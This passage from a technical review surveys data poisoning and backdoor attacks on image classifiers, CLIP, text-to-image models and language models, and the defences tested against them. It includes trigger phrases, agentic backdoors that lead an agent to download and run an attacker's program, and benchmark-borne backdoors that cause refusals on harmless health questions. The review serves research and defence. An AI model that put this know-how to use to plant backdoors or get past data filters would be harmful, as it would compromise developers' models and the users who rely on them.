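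When Geiping and colleagues tested the bullseye polytope with 500 poisons and last-layer retraining, spectral signatures and activation clustering each cut its success rate from 100 per cent to zero, and clean accuracy hardly changed. The filters did not stop the random-pixel patch. Its success rate was 69.89 per cent without a filter, 68.62 per cent with spectral signatures and 79.72 per cent with activation clustering, and filtering lowered clean accuracy from about 92 per cent to between 77 and 81 per cent.

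The polytope attack has to gather its poisons around a target from another class, far from the other images that share their label, whereas patched trucks can remain among the other trucks. With half of the class patched, they are also too numerous to be a small minority of odd images. This cannot be the whole reason the two filters failed, because they also failed in the extended experiments of Borgnia and colleagues with only a tenth of the class patched.

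Some optimised attacks are harder to filter than the polytope attack. Gradient matching needs no collision, and in the extended experiments it succeeded 95 per cent of the time after filtering with spectral signatures and 30 per cent of the time after filtering with activation clustering.

More recently, *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) compares four attacks with true labels and a budget of 1 per cent. *Narcissus* uses a computed trigger. The other three use a fixed patch, a blended pattern and a faint wave respectively, and select which images of the class to poison. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10.

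| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Confusion training | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Narcissus* | 91.2% | 4.3% | 12.4% | 9.9% | 13.1% |
| Patch | 89.7% | 89.2% | 89.6% | 80.7% | 27.2% |
| Blended pattern | 93.8% | 93.8% | 56.1% | 56.8% | 46.2% |
| Wave | 93.7% | 93.8% | 76.1% | 76.1% | 34.0% |

The three older filters caught the computed trigger but did little against the fixed patch. SPECTRE refines the spectral approach. Confusion training adds deliberately mislabelled clean images, which make the clean data hard for the network to learn, so the poisons stand out.

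SAGE, the new filter, did much better against the patch, but it requires someone to have already identified two poisons and 20 clean images. It compares every other image with these 22, using features from a network trained on a different dataset, and discards images that resemble the known poisons more than the clean examples. When the attacker replaced the patch with a blended pattern, the attack's success rate against SAGE rose from 27.2 to 46.2 per cent, so switching to another fixed rule can make an attack more successful without any computation aimed at the defence.

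Han and colleagues also report strong results against triggerless attacks, but these are harder to interpret. One defence, Deep k-NN, filters images by comparing each one's label with those of its nearest neighbours. At a bound of 16 steps, it removed only about 39 of the 500 gradient-matching poisons, but the attack's success fell from 95 to 10 per cent. Clean accuracy also fell, from 94.9 to 90.1 per cent, although the filter discarded only about 225 of 50,000 images. Removing so few images should hardly affect accuracy, so the defended networks may have trained under different settings from the undefended ones. That alone could have weakened the attack. The backdoor tests used one training recipe throughout, so they don't have this problem.

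Han and colleagues discuss adaptive attacks on SAGE but leave testing them to future work. In principle, an attacker could add a term to the poisoning objective that keeps the poisons' features away from those of known poisons. Given the four-image mixup result, a low success rate for poisons that ignore the defence is weak evidence of how poisons recomputed to evade it would perform.

### Reconstructing a shared trigger

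A defender can also inspect the finished model. A backdoor has to respond to the same trigger on many images, so the defender can search for one small pattern that sends many clean images to the same class. Let M be a mask that marks where the pattern goes, C its colours and t the suspected class. In simplified notation, the defender chooses M and C to minimise

> Σ L(F((1 − M)·x + M·C), t) + β × (size of M)

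The sum runs over a small set of clean images x, and β sets the weight the search gives to keeping the mask small. Neural Cleanse, an early method of this kind, repeats the search for every class and flags a class as suspicious if it needs a much smaller mask than the rest.

*Gradient Shaping* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) investigated why reconstructing triggers by gradient descent works so well. A backdoored network often tolerates more noise on the trigger than on the ordinary features of an image. Many variations of the patch therefore set off the backdoor, and gradient descent only has to find one of them. In a comparison of ten attacks, Neural Cleanse generally detected triggers more easily when they tolerated more noise. The robustness that should help a patch survive random noise in training thus also makes it easier to reconstruct. The paper also showed that a backdoor can work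 without this tolerance, so attackers can make reconstruction harder.

According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoor detection, methods that reconstruct the trigger performed acceptably in more than half of the programme's rounds. The report warns that they assume a small, consistent trigger and can struggle when several triggers lead to the same class. A survey by Abbasi and colleagues similarly finds that reconstruction suits fixed, reusable patches but often misses blended patterns and triggers that differ from image to image. *InverTune* (2025) reports progress on whole-image triggers in models that match images with text.

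Neural Cleanse does not always work against attacks that use a patch at test time. When Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman tried it on *Sleeper Agent*, the attack succeeded 85.11 per cent of the time, compared with 83.48 per cent without a defence. One likely reason is that the attack's patch is meant to work on images from only one class, whereas Neural Cleanse usually searches for a pattern that works on images from every class.

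Once defenders have reconstructed a trigger, they can put it on clean images and train the model to label them correctly. The reconstruction need not be accurate. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) notes that, if the defender knows the attacker's class, even using randomly generated images in place of the trigger can bring the attack's success rate below 30 per cent. More precise reconstructions gave better repairs in its tests. But *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) found that other patterns, computed separately for each input, could still set off a backdoor after a repair had reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance level.

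*NT-ML* (2025) compares six repairs that retrain or prune the model without needing the trigger. On CIFAR-100, five cut the plain patch's success rate from 92.61 per cent to below 1 per cent, and the sixth cut it to 10.82 per cent. The computed trigger of *Narcissus* started lower, at 55.81 per cent, but still succeeded between 5.38 and 29.48 per cent of the time after the repairs. As with other computed triggers, some of the errors counted as successes may not come from the poisoning. In these trials, the fixed patch was harder to filter out of the data than the computed trigger but easier to remove from the model.

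Triggerless poisoning gives the defender no shared pattern to reconstruct, and its effects are also hard to remove from a trained model. *Delta-Influence* (2024) tests an unlearning method on both a corner patch and *Witches' Brew*, and describes *Witches' Brew* as a strong poison that earlier researchers had struggled to remove.

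## Fixed and optimised poisons in web-scale training

Most of the experiments so far used curated images with labels that people had checked, but models trained on the web rarely have such labels. An image-text model learns from pictures and the captions beside them, and a language model learns to continue documents. An attacker who writes a web page also writes its captions and text, so false labels are much easier to supply. The attacker usually knows little about the model or the rest of its data, which makes it harder to build a good surrogate. Both conditions favour poisoning by a fixed rule over poisoning by optimisation.

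### Captions in place of labels

CLIP, an image-text model from OpenAI, has one network that turns an image a into features f(a) and another that turns a caption b into features g(b). Training raises the inner product ⟨f(a), g(b)⟩ for an image and its own caption and lowers it for mismatched pairs. To classify a photograph, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the class whose caption has the highest inner product with the photograph.

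Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked an open-source version of CLIP in two ways. To make the model misclassify a single image, they added copies of that image to the training data with captions describing the wrong class. To plant a backdoor, they pasted one small patch onto many different images and captioned them with descriptions of the attacker's chosen class.

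| Attack | Poisons | Training pairs | Share poisoned | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | 3 | 3 million | 0.0001% | 40% |
| Single image | 15 | 15 million | 0.0001% | 20% |
| Patch | 300 | 3 million | 0.01% | 50% |

They trained 32 models for each measurement, so the 40 per cent figure has a standard error of nearly nine points. The single-image attack succeeds when the model chooses the attacker's class from 1,000 possibilities.

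Both attacks follow a fixed rule. The single-image attack uses the mislabelled copy described earlier, with a false caption instead of a false label, so an attacker who writes the captions can attack one unmodified photograph without optimisation.

Captions create a difficulty that ordinary labels don't. If every copy of the image had the same caption, training could reduce the loss by moving the caption's features towards the image's and leaving the image's features unchanged. Carlini and Terzis therefore gave the copies varied captions, because moving the features of one image is easier than moving those of many captions.

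They also varied the size of the dataset. To save computing time, they measured how much the patch increased the similarity between the features of different images, instead of the attack's success rate. By this measure, 300 poisons worked about equally well among 50,000 pairs and among 3 million. With 75 poisons, the effect persisted up to about a million pairs and then weakened. Larger networks were easier to attack. The backdoor never worked in a network with 1 million parameters, but worked in every run with 30 million.

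### A phrase in place of a patch

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. The attacker puts a trigger phrase, a fixed string of characters, into some training documents and follows it with an example of the behaviour they want. The phrase corresponds to the patch in *BadNets*, and the text after it corresponds to the false label.

An attacker can supply such documents at several stages of training. Zhao and colleagues point out that poison can enter a language model during pre-training on a huge body of text, and later during fine-tuning and training on human preferences. Pre-training takes most of its text from the public web.

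Earlier experiments on pre-training assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1 per cent. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption they would be harder to poison because the attacker would need more poisoned text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by keeping the number of poisoned documents constant while increasing the size of the model and its training data.

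They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model saw about 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the best ratio for a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount of text. For each configuration, they trained versions with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds per version, for a total of 72 models.

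The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured this by comparing the perplexity of the model's continuations of 300 test prompts with and without the phrase. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable, and an increase of 50 corresponded to visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough.

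The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest model, a share about 22 times smaller. In this experiment the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, and that range applies only to this behaviour.

Gibberish is easy to test because it appears without any fine-tuning, but it is a crude behaviour, so the researchers also tried a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a halfway point and varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Putting many poisons in the same batch made each one less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

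Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisons needed.

### Why more clean text dilutes a trigger so little

Ordinary documents don't contain a rare trigger phrase, so training on them doesn't directly counteract what the model learns from the poisons. The same was true of the clean data in the two-number example. Manoj and Blum's proof and the later one-poison theorem support the same conclusion, but neither covers large language models.

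Clean training can weaken a backdoor by changing the parameters that support it. When Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia without poisons for at least 1,700 steps, the success rate of the language-switching backdoor slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poisons into the earlier data, but they had too few cases to find a pattern.

General damage to a model depends on the poisoned share instead. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text when a share ε of the training tokens is corrupted. It roughly followed the form

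> Δ = Cεᵃ

where C and a depend on the model and the length of training. They prove that under smooth conditions the exponent is generally 2, because the clean model is at the bottom of its loss and a small displacement in any direction costs little. A tenth of the poison would then do a hundredth of the damage. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, which they explain by rare, extreme examples in the data. Their experiments involve no backdoor, so they neither confirm nor contradict the constant count, but they help to explain why a backdoored model can keep its ordinary quality.

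### Later tests of the constant count

The 2025 experiments left open whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with models that operate a computer by issuing commands. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned, and then put each model through clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent download and run the attacker's program.

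They compared two triggers. One was a rare string that the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was a kind of file path that can occur naturally on the victim's machine, so the attacker doesn't have to insert anything later. A language model wrote the poisoned documents, but nobody optimised them against a surrogate. The table gives the success rates after all the clean training.

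| Model size | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A prompt counts as a success in these rates if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. The columns are only roughly comparable because the triggers appeared in different tasks. Still, the rare string, the closest equivalent of a pasted patch, was far from reliable. Clean models never issued the command, and poisoned ones did so in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts without a trigger.

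The backdoor was barely visible right after pre-training. It appeared once fine-tuning had taught the model the format an agent works in, and the later stages removed little of it. A developer who tested only the pre-trained model could therefore miss it.

All three models saw the same amount of clean and poisoned text, so the experiment isolates the effect of model size and does not test whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the training data grow. The results suggest that 250 documents may be too few for a reliable backdoor of this kind. The main experiment used about 100 million poisoned tokens, while the 250 gibberish documents contained about 420,000. With 500,000 poisoned tokens, or 0.0005 per cent of the training data, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter model still succeeded some of the time.

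*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also found that a larger model was easier to poison, in this case during fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. A backdoor that worked at least 90 per cent of the time took 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 15 in one with 7 billion. The result for the larger model comes from three seeds. These tests support the view that a model's size does not protect it, although the number of poisoned examples needed varies with the behaviour and the stage of training.

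### Optimised pictures for text-to-image models

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to optimise poisons for models trained on scraped pictures. The attack is designed to make a text-to-image model draw the wrong thing for an everyday word, for example a cat whenever a prompt mentions a dog. It needs no trigger and affects everyone who uses the word.

The researchers' unoptimised baseline pairs pictures of cats with captions about dogs. They tested it on a model trained from scratch on a million image-caption pairs, including an average of 2,260 clean pairs related to each attacked word. An automatic classifier counted the attack as successful in 77 per cent of generated images with 500 poisons and 92 per cent with 1,000. It counted less than 8 per cent of a clean model's images as wrong.

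The optimised attack keeps the captions accurate. It uses feature collision, as in *Poison Frogs*, to bring the features of natural dog photographs close to those of generated cat pictures, and it penalises visible changes beyond a set limit. Across the four models tested, 50 poisons gave success rates of about 70 to 80 per cent, and 200 gave more than 84 per cent.

The attack needs far fewer poisons than the simple baseline, but the altered pixels may not be the main reason. The attack also selects captions that centre on the chosen word and uses very typical pictures of the false subject, so all the poisons push the model in the same direction. When Shan and colleagues adapted an earlier method that also shifts an image's features, a successful attack needed 800 poisons, about as many as the baseline. Comparing the attack with unaltered, equally typical cat pictures under equally focused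 dog captions would show how much the pixel optimisation adds. The optimisation most clearly helps to hide the attack, because the finished picture looks like a dog and matches its caption.

Here the number of poisons needed rose in proportion to the clean data about the attacked word, at about 2 per cent of that data. Clean pictures of dogs counteract poisons that train a model to link "dog" with cats, whereas clean documents seldom contain a trigger phrase. Even so, 2 per cent of the pictures of one subject is a tiny share of a large dataset. In the LAION-Aesthetic dataset of 600 million pairs, more than 92 per cent of nouns appear in fewer than 0.04 per cent of the captions.

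In the main tests, the attacker had the feature extractor of the clean version of the victim model, although Shan and colleagues also report strong transfer to other models. The optimised triggers for diffusion models required more access, because those attackers did the fine-tuning themselves.

### Optimised text

Text is harder to optimise than pictures, because an attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but cannot change a word by a small amount. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) worked around this by giving each position in a poisoned text a probability for every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities can change gradually, so gradient descent can adjust them. After optimisation, the method draws tokens from them.

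The method uses gradient matching, as in *Witches' Brew*, but here training on the poisons imitates training on a secret prompt and response, neither of which appears in the data. It is meant for dataset owners, who could later query someone else's model with the secret prompt to find out whether it had trained on their data.

Bouaziz and colleagues tested models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In one experiment, poisons made up 0.003 per cent of the training tokens of a 360-million-parameter model. They compared three ways of planting four secrets by calculating the probability that a model not exposed to the poisons would match the responses equally well by chance. That probability was as low as 10⁻¹⁴ for the optimised poisons, but no lower than 10⁻⁴ for a baseline that scattered pairs of tokens from the prompt and response through random text.

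Inserting the secret prompt and response word for word was the simplest method and the most effective. Optimised poisons were less effective than this fixed rule, but they kept the secret out of the training data, where a search for repeated text might have found it.

A response token counted as a match if it was among the model's few most likely predictions, up to the top 20. These probabilities are therefore not attack success rates, and a strong result does not mean that the model would always produce the response. Detecting misuse of a dataset requires less control over the model than an attacker would usually want.

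The poisons also look like strings of unrelated words. A standard text-quality filter classified every one as low quality, so a developer using it would have removed them all. The method assumes that its user knows the victim's architecture and tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, but it works across different model sizes. Poisons computed on the largest model worked better against the smallest model than poisons computed on a model of that size.

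### Fixed triggers in benchmark data

An attacker who only posts text online cannot be sure that a developer will collect it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who gives developers a reason to use the poisoned data. Developers compare models by their scores on benchmarks (shared sets of test questions) and look for training data that raises those scores. The attacker publishes a benchmark, or a dataset for improving at one, and training on it raises the score but also plants a backdoor.

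The poisons used fixed triggers and false labels, without gradient-based optimisation. The attacker wanted the model to choose the first option when the options in a multiple-choice question had a certain format, to call text about AI negative in a sentiment test, and to refuse to answer open-ended questions about certain harmless health topics.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, in five scenarios. In some, the developer trained on a poisoned training set, and in others on the benchmark's own test questions or on new questions that a language model had derived from them. The poisoned share was 2 to 10 per cent. The benchmark score rose in all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario, and the backdoor succeeded on 82.33 to 100 per cent of new inputs with the trigger.

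Some of the gains in score are weak evidence of the data's quality, because a model that has trained on the test questions will do well on them. With an untouched test set, the gains ranged from 2.28 to 37.26 percentage points, and the backdoors succeeded at least 91.67 per cent of the time.

The choice of fixed text trigger mattered most when a language model rewrote the questions. Rare strings never survived, and invisible characters survived in at most 0.8 per cent of cases. The option format survived every time and the subject of AI almost every time, because a rewrite normally preserves the form of the answers and the meaning of the text. A further step that removed questions too similar to the original test did not remove the backdoors that used these last two triggers.

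Two filters for unusual text or high loss caught almost none of the poisons. But after two rounds of training on the poisoned data, a poisoned example had a higher loss than a clean one at most 3 per cent of the time, so a filter for unusually low loss might have worked well. A model that has already learned the trigger has a low loss on poisoned examples. Turner and colleagues had found their mislabelled images among the highest losses, but they used a classifier trained on trusted data, which had not learned the trigger.

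The results come from one run per setting. When Wu and colleagues poisoned preference training instead of ordinary fine-tuning, the success rate was at most 30 per cent.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Getting text into a training corpus is the step with the most support outside the laboratory. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Carlini and others, which estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens. That would poison about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models. The study estimated what was feasible and did not record an attack. The poisoned text would also have to pass the developer's filters, and the attacker might not find out whether it had.

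The benchmark attack relies on developers training on test questions to improve their rankings. Wu and colleagues cite press reports alleging that this has happened. They did not measure whether a higher score would persuade a developer to adopt an unfamiliar dataset, and they did not test poisons that reach the developer through a web crawl.

In one experiment, Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and the number of poisons again mattered more than the amount of clean data. They poisoned only their own copy of the model, with data they had supplied, so other users were not exposed. Hu and colleagues also used models and a corpus under their own control for their complete attack, from pre-training to a finished agent.

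*Nightshade* could put optimised poisons on the web without a conventional attacker. Shan and colleagues propose that artists and companies whose pictures are scraped against their wishes use it to make unauthorised training costly. A developer would then scrape optimised poisons made by many owners, each protecting different pictures. In the paper's tests, 250 simultaneous attacks on different words left Stable Diffusion XL unable to produce meaningful images for any prompt.
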